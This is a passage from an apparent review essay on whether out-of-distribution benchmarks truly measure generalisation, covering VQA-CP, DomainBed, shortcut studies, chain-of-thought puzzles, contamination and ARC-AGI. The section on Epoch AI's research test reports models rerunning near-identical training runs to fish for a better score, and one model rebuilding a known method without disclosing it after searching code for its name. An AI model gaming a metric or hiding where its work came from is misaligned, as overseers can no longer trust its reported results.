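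The ordinary score is misleading when a clue that worked in training stops working or reverses, as a chest tube does when the patients haven't been treated yet. It is also a poor guide when the training data come from only a few sources, as with the five hospitals, or when one of the models being compared has trained on the benchmark's examples and another has not. Fixing the labels and adding test items won't remove these problems, because careless labelling and small tests don't cause them.

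Nobody can tell from the ordinary score which of these situations applies. The satellite models and the tumour models both scored well on familiar data, and it took labelled data from later years and from another hospital to show that the ranking held for the satellite models but collapsed for the tumour models. Where a line does appear, developers don't need to repeat the expensive test for every small change to a model. A satellite company could test a varied group of models on recent images once, confirm that the order holds, and then rely on ordinary tests for similar models until the world or its training method changes.

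## Whether out-of-distribution benchmarks measure generalisation

A satellite company that tests its models on recent images learns how well they perform on recent images, which is all it needs to know. But researchers who publish an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark usually want a high score to show that a training method copes with unfamiliar data in general, or at least that a model has stopped relying on shortcuts. Even people who want OOD tests can doubt that the existing ones show this, and a benchmark of questions about photographs gives them good reason to.

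### Answering without looking

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, and usually chooses from a list of more than a thousand answers. It can guess many of the answers without using the picture. In the popular dataset VQA v2, for example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". The benchmark VQA-CP ("changing priors") is meant to catch models that guess in this way. It groups the VQA v2 questions into 65 types by their first few words, then divides them between training and test so that the common answers to each type differ. If most of the training answers to one type are "yes", most of the test answers are likely to be "no". The questions can still be answered from the pictures.

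Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how researchers were using this benchmark and found three bad practices:

- Most methods exploited knowledge of how the makers had divided the questions. One even used the question types from which they had built the split.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost everybody chose settings, and decided when to stop training, by looking at test scores.
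- To show that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained the model on VQA v2, where the common answers are more balanced. The ordinary score they reported therefore belonged to a different model.

To show how far these practices could go, the researchers built some methods that are useless by design. One of them counts how often each answer goes with each type of question in training, then answers at random with the proportions inverted. It ignores the picture and everything in the question after the first few words. Suppose 90 percent of the training answers to a type of yes-or-no question are "yes" and 90 percent of the test answers are "no". The method then answers "no" 90 percent of the time and gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the test questions right. Guessing in the original proportions would get 18 percent.

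The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four columns of figures are for the OOD test:

| Method | Yes/no | Numbers | Other | All | All, data held out from training | All, after retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| Best published result | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | 52.0 | | |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
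| Ordinary model, favourite answer removed | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary model with wrong-picture penalty | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

(The best published results come from different methods in different columns.)

Random answers beat every published method on yes/no and number questions, but fail on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers. The method in the last row also trains on questions paired with the wrong picture, and learns to give the right answer a low score for those pairs. It scores highest overall on the OOD test, but more than ten points below the ordinary model on data held out from its own training set. After the usual retraining on VQA v2, the gap appears to be less than three points.

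Choosing models by their test-set scores makes this worse. Random answers do better than a trained model on some questions, so a model can score highest before it has learned much. A researcher who stops training when the test score peaks may then select a model because it has learned less.

Teney and colleagues would keep VQA-CP but hold out 8,000 of its training questions and test the same model on both those and the OOD test, which exposes the inverted guesser. They also recommend concentrating on the "other" questions, where guessing hardly helps. With a weaker wrong-picture penalty, accuracy on these questions rose from 44.0 to 46.0 percent on the OOD test but fell by about two points on the held-out data, so the inflated scores may include some real improvement. For future benchmarks, they suggest including several kinds and sizes of shift, and adding pairs of questions or pictures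 in which a small change alters the right answer.

### Choosing settings for an unknown test

Adding a validation set to VQA-CP would be difficult, as it would be for any OOD benchmark. Researchers normally choose a model's settings using held-out data from the same distribution as the test. If the test distribution is supposed to be unknown, they cannot have such data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this as part of the learning problem. In their collection, DomainBed, each dataset comes from several domains, meaning sources or styles such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one of them, and the remaining one is the test. They compare three ways of choosing settings:

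- Hold back some data from every training domain. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, and keep the settings that do best on the omitted ones. This assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, are a sample from some larger population of domains.
- Use labelled data from the test domain. They call this "oracle" selection and don't accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark. In their own experiments they limited each algorithm to 20 looks.

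Each approach to choosing a training method's settings depends on an assumption about the unknown domain, so "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

The choice can decide which method wins. One of the seven datasets consists of coloured handwritten digits, and the connection between colour and answer changes from domain to domain. A method called IRM tries to use only features whose connection with the answer stays the same in every training domain. The table compares it with ordinary training, and also gives the averages over all seven datasets:

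| Data used to choose settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training (%) | Coloured digits: IRM (%) | All datasets: ordinary training (%) | All datasets: best specialised method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training data | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Omitted training domains | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

IRM is almost 12 points better than ordinary training on the coloured digits when settings are chosen on the test domain, but it has no advantage when they are chosen on held-back training data. This is probably because colour still helps on the held-back data, so this procedure favours settings that use it. Even if the method works and only the choice of settings fails, someone who wanted to use IRM on unfamiliar data would have the same trouble finding the good settings.

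Specialised methods and ordinary training nearly tied however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Across 45,900 networks, no specialised method was ahead by more than one point on average. Their ordinary training also beat the best earlier results on four of the datasets, including PACS, the dataset with the four styles of picture mentioned above, where it scored 85.7 percent to the earlier 84.5. They attribute this partly to a larger network and more varied training images, and they grant that the specialised methods might benefit from the same improvements. They also question whether the tests are reasonable and ask, as Geiger and colleagues would, why anyone should expect a network that has seen only realistic photographs to recognise cartoons.

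Later comparisons show slightly better results for the specialised methods. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared ten algorithms. The best, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, beat ordinary training by 3.3 points on average. It stayed first when the researchers replaced the usual starting network, pretrained on labelled photographs, with networks pretrained without labels, but other methods' ranks changed a lot. With one of the new starting networks, RSC rose from seventh place to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. However, large differences in rank can reflect small differences in score. With another starting network, only 0.4 points separated second place from seventh.

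*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows a similar spread on PACS, where ordinary training scores 83.8 percent, compared with 86.4 for a method called SAGM and 81.1 for IRM. Another method, DynMoE, averages 85.2 percent, but on sketches it scores more than five points below ordinary training. Here too the average hides a failure, as Salaudeen and colleagues warned.

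Some of the progress on DomainBed may have little to do with the methods. Recent entries start from networks already trained to match hundreds of millions of pictures with captions. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) split the test pictures by whether such a network already matched them well with their labels. All the methods tested did poorly on the badly matched pictures, and the newest did no better on these than older ones. Comparing this year's scores with those from 2020 is therefore no fairer a test of the methods than comparing T5's with BERT's was.

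### Shortcuts in both datasets

An OOD test can also fail to measure generalisation because its data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Suppose a model answers questions about a passage by picking a name that appears near words from the question. If the right answer usually appears there in both datasets, the model will score well on both, and its OOD score will look like evidence of understanding.

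In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared OOD scores with direct measurements of models' reliance on shortcuts. They ranked ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about passages, by their scores on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as OOD tests. They also ranked the models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing the first name of the right type (a person for "who", a place for "where") or favouring answers of a certain length. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can answer and those it can't, and measured how much less accurate each model was on the second group.

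To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. For each pair of models, one checks whether both rankings put the same model ahead, and then calculates

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs.

A τ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means they have the reverse order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.70 means the rankings agree on about 38 of them. In the table, a high τ means the models with the best scores on a dataset also tend to rely least on shortcuts. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a model on each dataset and measured its average loss on the SQuAD questions that the shortcuts can't answer.

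| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Loss after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

(A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher values of τ for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.87 and 0.78.)

Two of the five OOD tests were much worse than the ordinary test for choosing a model. Someone choosing by NaturalQuestions would have picked T5-Large, whose average loss was 4.65 percent, over a model with an average loss of 3.61 percent.

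The last column shows that datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) had already suspected that datasets share shortcuts, because methods for removing shortcuts raised OOD scores by more than any drop in reliance on them could explain.

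But shared shortcuts can't explain why some tests did so badly. TriviaQA gave the best ranking even though training on it strongly encourages shortcuts, and NaturalQuestions gave the worst even though training on it doesn't. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting is the cause. SearchQA puts markers between pieces of text and NaturalQuestions has references inside its passages, so a model's score may depend largely on how well it handles such formatting.

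The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary test, since its scores and the measurements of shortcuts come from the same SQuAD questions. It also covers only known shortcuts, and the tests fail to detect an important one of these, answer length. Models lost between 10 and 17 percent of their accuracy when answer length was unhelpful, usually more than for any other shortcut, but no dataset's ranking correlated with this loss at a τ above 0.29.

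### Do tests of the same ability agree?

If several benchmarks measure one ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes checked this for compositionality in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* by training six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are artificial, while GeoQuery and Spider contain human-written questions that a model must translate into database queries.

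The average τ between two different splits was 0.22. Part of this disagreement is noise, because repeated training runs on the same split had a τ of only 0.76. Of 153 pairs of splits, ten reached 0.7, and several of those paired an ordinary random split with a compositional one. For example, τ was 0.84 between the random split of GeoQuery and a split of Spider that tests unfamiliar query structures. An ordinary test on one dataset could therefore agree more closely with an OOD test on another than most OOD tests agreed with each other.

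The results give only limited support to the defence that "compositionality" covers several abilities and that a test with longer sentences needn't agree with a test of new word combinations. Between tests of longer sentences on the four datasets, the average τ was 0.16, and τ for SCAN and GeoQuery was −0.09. Overall, splits of the same dataset made in different ways agreed slightly better (0.38) than splits of different datasets made in the same way (0.32), so the choice of dataset made more difference than the kind of generalisation the split was meant to test.

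The pretrained models T5 and BART score similarly on the COGS gaps, at 83 and 79 percent, but on SCAN's "jump" test T5 scores 95 percent and BART 0.4 percent. A paper that used only COGS would give quite a different impression of BART from one that used only SCAN.

With six models there are only 15 pairs, so one reversed pair changes τ by about 0.13. Five of the six scored below 0.5 percent on the "jump" test, and their order there is probably due to chance. Sun and colleagues found no relation between how hard two splits were and how well they agreed, so scores near zero can't be the main reason splits disagree. Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed much better with each other, at 0.54, which suggests that some of the disagreement is specific to artificial languages.

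### When training on the test doesn't help

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt, about the benchmarks used for reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its final answer is right. The researchers trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0 percent in both cases, up from 68.8 before training. When the researchers instead trained the model to reproduce given solutions, it scored 64.2 percent after training on the test set and 42.0 after training on worked solutions to the training problems.

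They conclude that, for models trained by reinforcement learning, keeping these test problems unseen is no longer enough to make them a useful measure of generalisation. But a model would also gain nothing from seeing the test if it had already learned everything the training problems could teach about this kind of mathematics. The gap alone doesn't show whether this happened or the test merely repeats the training set, so the argument depends on their other experiments.

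One study trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on groups of problems that were progressively less like the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems, although a smaller model showed the same pattern.

In another test, they changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new rule in the question, for example that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and in one example the model applied the usual order. The question supplies the rule, so nobody can call the test unfair on the ground that the training data left the answer open. The result shows a weakness that the ordinary score hides, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness,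 since every model compared had already had that training.

### What better procedure can repair

A defender of OOD testing can fairly say that most of these problems come from how the tests are carried out, and that researchers can fix them without giving up OOD tests. Researchers can test the same model on ordinary and shifted data, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and repeat training runs before claiming that one method is better. They can also check a proposed test set for the shortcuts they want to expose, and remove formatting unrelated to the task. VQA-CP would have caused much less confusion if its users had tested the same model on both kinds of data.

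Repeated use of a test set is harder to deal with. Suppose that 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 items and reports the best score. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.4 points in either direction. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7 percent on average. A larger test set reduces this expected gain, to less than 0.3 points with 100,000 items.

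A researcher who keeps the best of 20 versions on an OOD test also learns something true about the shift, because some settings suit the test domain better than others. IRM's 70.2 percent on the coloured digits is an example. A larger test set would only identify such settings more reliably. Teney and colleagues also argue that tuning on the test is riskier under a shift, because the best settings for the test are likely to be far from the best settings for the training data. Models kept nearly the same order on the new photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. This suggests that ordinary benchmarks can withstand a good deal of reuse, but it gives little reassurance about a benchmark whose test set reverses the training answers.

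Limiting researchers' access to test results helps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to every score before the researcher sees it, a technique borrowed from data privacy. Yu and colleagues found that using several test domains reduces the advantage gained by choosing a model's settings based on test results. On one photograph dataset, this advantage was 1.26 points when the settings were chosen for a single domain and 0.72 when the same settings had to be used for three.

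No such limit can remove what people learn by reading about a benchmark. Anyone who knows that VQA-CP reverses the common answers can build a method around that fact without opening the test file. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation "contradictory", because evaluating a model on a new domain already uses that domain. Taken literally, this is too strong, since one evaluation at the end of a project does not change the model. But it does apply when researchers in a field reuse the same domains for years and build each new method on the ones that scored well.

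Whether this knowledge spoils the test depends on whether it is useful elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz forbid researchers to rotate the training images when the test consists of artificially rotated digits, because the benchmark's designer created that shift and it is widely known. They consider prior knowledge sensible for shifts that arise naturally. For example, a researcher who knows that hospitals stain tissue slides differently might vary the slides' colours in training. This exploits a known feature of the tumour benchmark, but it should also help at hospitals outside the benchmark, because their staining differs too. Knowing that VQA-CP reverses its answers, by contrast, does not help with photographs outside the benchmark. A fixed, published shift can therefore remain a good test of whether models cope with that shift, but it becomes less useful for testing whether they cope with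 unexpected ones, and better rules for using it can only slow that decline.

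## What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet

A published test also loses value when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. With COGS, anyone can open the training file and confirm that no sentence has "hedgehog" as an object. Outsiders can't check the training data of a commercial language model this way, because its developer trained it on a large part of the web and discloses little about what else it used.

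This weakens both sides of the dispute. One has to know what the training data contained to excuse a failure on the ground that the data never showed the answer, or to credit a success to generalisation.

A chatbot that solves a puzzle about five neighbours, their pets and their favourite drinks may have worked out the answer, or it may have memorised a puzzle that is all over the web. Its developer may also have trained it on a million similar puzzles generated for the purpose, in which case a search of the training data for this particular puzzle would find nothing. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42, argues that developers no longer need a benchmark's questions to raise a score on it, because they can produce similar data from a description of the questions.

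Evaluators have tried to ensure that test material is unfamiliar by training small models on data they know completely, by altering familiar material, and by asking about things that did not exist when training ended.

### A language of shuffled letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built their own language so they could be certain what was new to the model. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Many people take these steps as a sign that the model can reason through problems that are new to it.

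The language consists of strings of letters and two operations. One operation, call it "encode", moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "cycle", moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. A question gives a string and two operations to carry out in order. The model has to write the string that results from the first operation and then the final answer. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on nothing else and then changed the pairs of operations between training and test:

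| Example of training questions | Example of test questions | Steps and answer both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, encode | Encode, encode | 100 |
| Every pair except cycle, cycle | Cycle, cycle | 0.01 |
| Encode, encode | Encode, cycle | 0 |
| Encode, encode | Cycle, cycle | 0 |

The tests in the last two rows are unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition. A network that has only ever seen "encode" cannot have learned what the sign for "cycle" means, so we can't infer anything about its reasoning from its score of zero. The second row shows a real failure. The training data included "cycle" as both a first and a second step, with the intermediate string written out each time, so a learner that kept a separate table for each operation would have had the information it needed.

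The errors show what the networks had learned instead. One network, trained only on "encode, cycle", had to encode HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step. Then it wrote the sign for "cycle" where the question had "encode" and answered HFCU. (The right answer is HUSP, since moving 13 places twice brings every letter back to where it began.)

Networks trained on "encode, cycle" and tested on "cycle, encode" got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. They still encoded first, which didn't affect the answers because these two operations give the same result in either order. The networks would have scored 100 percent on a benchmark that checked only the answers. When the researchers used two operations whose order does matter, the networks got both the steps and the answers wrong.

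Changes of length were just as damaging. Networks trained on four-letter strings scored 0 percent on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ to encode and cycle, one dropped a letter and answered TYYV. This test is less clearly fair, because every string in training had four letters, so a rule that answers always have four letters fits the data perfectly. When the researchers packed several strings together in training, so that the text varied in length, performance on new lengths improved.

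Adding examples of an unseen pair of operations, at a rate of about 15 in 100,000, let the networks learn it quickly and recover much of their lost performance. In the terms of the inoculation experiments, this points to a gap in the training data. Zhao and colleagues call the improvement a patch, and they have some evidence for this, because adding new letter combinations at a similar rate helped only with combinations close to the added ones.

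They also offer a theorem, which resembles the ceiling on target error from Ben-David and colleagues:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here R̂_train is the average penalty on n training examples, B is the largest penalty a single answer can receive, and the last term accounts for chance in the sampling (the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ). Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If training never contains "cycle, cycle" and the test contains nothing else, that event goes from probability 0 to probability 1, so Δ is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible penalty. Every model satisfies this bound, including one that makes no mistakes, so the theorem can't explain why these networks failed, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

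### Do small models tell us about large ones?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that their experiment can't support such a broad claim, and gives three reasons.

He thinks the model, a network of about 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was too small. He points out that nobody could build a useful reasoning model on even the much larger language models of a few years ago. This objection is weaker now, because the version that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 includes networks of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. It also includes two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on the letter puzzles. Both language models got 100 percent on familiar pairs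 of operations, but on a new combination of familiar operations LLaMA got 8.5 percent and Qwen got 0.01 percent. After training on two-step questions, both got less than 1 percent of one-step and three-step questions right.

But the researchers fine-tuned these models for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, roughly three million two-step answers in one rigid format. That training may lead a model to produce two steps whatever it could do before. The researchers also didn't explain in English that "cycle" means moving the first letter to the end, as an ordinary user would. The result is good evidence about what narrow fine-tuning does to a large model, but weaker evidence about the reasoning the model had already learned from the web.

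Goedecke's other technical objection is that applying two operations in order is computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning, for him, involves choosing between approaches and giving up on bad ones, which is why the written reasoning of large models is full of words like "wait". The letter puzzles never require this. He is right that the experiment leaves out something important, and a model that can notice its mistakes might have noticed that it wrote "cycle" for "encode". But reasoning also includes plain computation, and whatever we call the task, a network that knew both operations failed to apply one of them twice.

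He also complains that the paper holds models to a standard no person meets. People use templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and do badly outside their own field. His complaint is a fair criticism of the word "mirage", which implies a contrast with something real. A comparison with people would not be hard to run. Researchers could teach adults encoding and cycling, much as Kim and Smolensky taught them an invented language.

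There is still a trade-off between testing a large model and knowing what its training data contained. Zhao and colleagues know exactly what was unfamiliar to their small networks, because they trained them on almost nothing. A large model's training data include letter codes, worked examples and probably programs that carry them out. The breadth of those data makes the large model's situation different, and also makes the data hard to inspect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of commercial training data limits how precisely anyone can test their account on the leading models.

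If nobody knows what a large model was trained on, the claim that it does better on questions close to its training data may be impossible to disprove. Any question it gets right can be counted as close to the data, and any it gets wrong as far from it. To avoid this, someone has to judge how unfamiliar a question is before looking at the model's answer.

### Changing what the model already knows

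An evaluator can create an unfamiliar task by changing a rule that every model has certainly learned. Chen and colleagues told a model to add before multiplying, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14, and its accuracy fell sharply. The evaluator can be confident, without knowing what was in the training data, that 14 is by far the more common answer in it.

Such a test measures whether a model can set a strong habit aside when told to. People find that hard too, so some drop in score is to be expected, and the comparison with ordinary problems can't show how large a drop would be reasonable. It would help to report how many of the wrong answers are right under the old rule, since this would separate a model that keeps answering 14 out of habit from one that answers 17 because it is making some other error. The test will also be useful only for a limited time, because developers who want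 models to be good at altered arithmetic can use a program to generate millions of problems for training.

With images, researchers have tried instead to measure how familiar a test is. CLIP is a widely used model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. If it recognises a sketch of a dog, researchers want to know how many sketches of dogs were in its training data. The drop in performance that Peng and colleagues measured on new combinations of objects and attributes suggests that such prior exposure matters a good deal.

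The poor results that Teterwak and colleagues found on badly matched pictures are harder to interpret, because a picture may match its label badly for reasons unrelated to training, such as blur. A cleaner experiment would remove every picture resembling the test pictures from the training collection and retrain the model. That requires money for retraining and access to the collection, which only the developer has in the case of a commercial model.

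Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) designed *OODBench* to test even closed models on unfamiliar images. They take photographs from four public collections, two of ordinary scenes and two of city streets, in which people have labelled the objects. For each object, CLIP and a similar model called BLIP-2 calculate how well the whole picture matches the object's name. An item counts as out-of-distribution if the match falls below a threshold or if another label matches better. A cup half hidden at the edge of a photograph of a horse would probably qualify. Items that only one model flags form an easier set, and items that both flag form a harder one. People check a sample of the items.

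The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Each object gives two questions, whether the picture contains it and whether the picture does not contain it, so a model that always says "yes" gets half of them right. These are some of the results:

| Model | Ordinary items (%) | Flagged by one scoring model (%) | Flagged by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
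| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A more important problem is the method. Lin and colleagues select items that are hard for two models to match, then observe that they are hard for other models too. Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtering applies here. A half-hidden cup may be difficult because few captions mention half-hidden cups, or because little of the cup is visible. The second difficulty would remain for a model trained only on half-hidden cups, and for a person.

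For open models, the researchers try to show directly that the items are unfamiliar by looking for matching picture-label pairs in the training data. They report that the overlap is small enough to ignore for 49 of 50 models. They can't do this for closed models, so they take the drop in score as a sign that the items are out-of-distribution. This is circular, because unfamiliarity can't explain a low score if the low score is the evidence of unfamiliarity.

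The prompt also made a large difference. Telling the models to break the problem down step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest items from 63.5 to 73.5 percent and lowered GPT-4o's on the ordinary items from 92 to 78 percent, although the pictures and training data were the same. OODBench is useful to someone who needs a car to notice a pedestrian at the edge of the frame, since the models missed many objects of this kind, but it doesn't show that the contents of their training data caused the misses.

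### Research the model had not read

A model's training cutoff date gives better evidence of novelty. If a method, fact or puzzle first appeared after that date, the model can't have read about it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI used this idea to test whether models can do machine-learning research on their own. The researchers chose a recent paper by humans that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models whose training data did not include the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Each model was told to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared the models' improvement with SDPO's.

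Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, so it achieved only 15 percent in the same amount of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

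By the time the researchers wrote up the results, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it, and also searched the code it was given for the name. So the test was uncontaminated for a few months at most, and only for some models. Whether a question is unfamiliar depends on the model being tested, and no benchmark stays unfamiliar permanently.

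The contaminated models were a useful control. They did better than Sol but still didn't match the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. The failure therefore can't be due only to the answer being new; the models also had trouble carrying out the idea. The second wheat model in WILDS was a control of the same kind. The result with the contaminated models comes from only one target method, so nobody can say how typical it is.

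Evaluators have also begun to use unpublished papers and to ask the papers' authors to grade what a model produces. This keeps the answer out of the training data, but each item takes a lot of expert time.

### Puzzles that are new but of a known kind

Writing new puzzles takes less effort. The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks to test systems on problems they have never seen. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles. The third, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, requires a system to adapt to new interactive environments as it goes along. The environments are small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work these out by trying things.

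Scores have risen very quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version's private puzzles was 91.25 percent in this year's competition, up from 24.03 percent the year before. Four teams passed 85 percent in the results, which came out on December 4. On the third version, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

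How far this shows generalisation depends on what one thinks is new about the puzzles. The competitors had not seen these particular puzzles, but they had seen many others in the same format and had a year to design systems for it. This is a harder version of the random split among camera traps in WILDS, where the test cameras were new but the training data already covered many different cameras. Goel would say that the description of the distribution was public, and that a description is now enough to prepare for it. The scores still reflect a considerable achievement, which is learning to solve an open-ended family of puzzles from examples, but a system that can do this may fail at the next family.

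The third version reveals less in advance, but its scores can vary with the test setup even when the games are equally unfamiliar to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard test software. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that it scored 99.9 percent with an arrangement called a provider adapter.

An earlier comparison suggests one possible source of such a gap. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead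 of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

The 13.3 percent score largely measured how badly the model copes with losing its memory, rather than how badly it copes with novelty. That demand was incidental, like the variable numbers in COGS. A general system should arguably manage with or without its memory, and ARC Prize has reason to want one standard for every company's models. But before attributing a low score on an unfamiliar task to unfamiliarity, evaluators need to check whether incidental demands like these contributed to it.

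### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics seems to be the perfect test item, because no training set can contain an answer that nobody has found. An overlooked paper might contain the answer, but a literature search can usually settle that. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

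These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasoning only reproduces patterns from training. Many of the proofs probably are new combinations of familiar techniques, as many human proofs are. But the "jump" test in SCAN and the "cycle, cycle" test also require combining familiar parts in a new way, and the small networks could not do it. Some of the ingredients seem to be new too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the papers that OpenAI released on a single day in October.

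Knowing that a problem was solved doesn't tell us how far it was from the training data. An open problem is one nobody has solved, which may be because it needs a strange idea, because it needs a very long calculation, or because few people tried. Only the first reason has much to do with distance from what is already written down. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the systems' 372 results are counterexamples, which can be found by checking enough candidates instead of by insight. Most of the results prove or disprove something in general.

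We also can't judge from the successes alone how often a model will succeed. OpenAI's model obtained its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9 percent. (Of the 372, it solved 63 percent completely and special cases of another 27 percent.) A single proof is enough to refute the claim that models can't go beyond their training data, however many attempts failed. But someone who wants to rely on a model in unfamiliar conditions needs to know its success rate, because a tumour detector that was right about 9 percent of difficult slides would be useless.

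Mathematics is also unusual because the axioms and the problem statement determine whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it. This matters for fairness because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the designer intended, as it does with a phrase like "the cake on the table" in COGS, and a model can discard a bad attempt without help. A hospital's warning system has no such check on whether the patterns it learned hold elsewhere.

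This may explain why the same year produced both the Riemann hypothesis result and the failure to rediscover SDPO. A training run gives a noisy result, and a model can reach a false conclusion, or mislead its readers, by repeating the run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most benchmarks for AI research cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. The two models in Epoch's test were older and had far fewer resources than the best systems in mathematics, so the comparison is imperfect. But neither result alone shows how models behave on new tasks, because how easily they can check their own work probably matters as much as how new the task is.

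### A matter of degree

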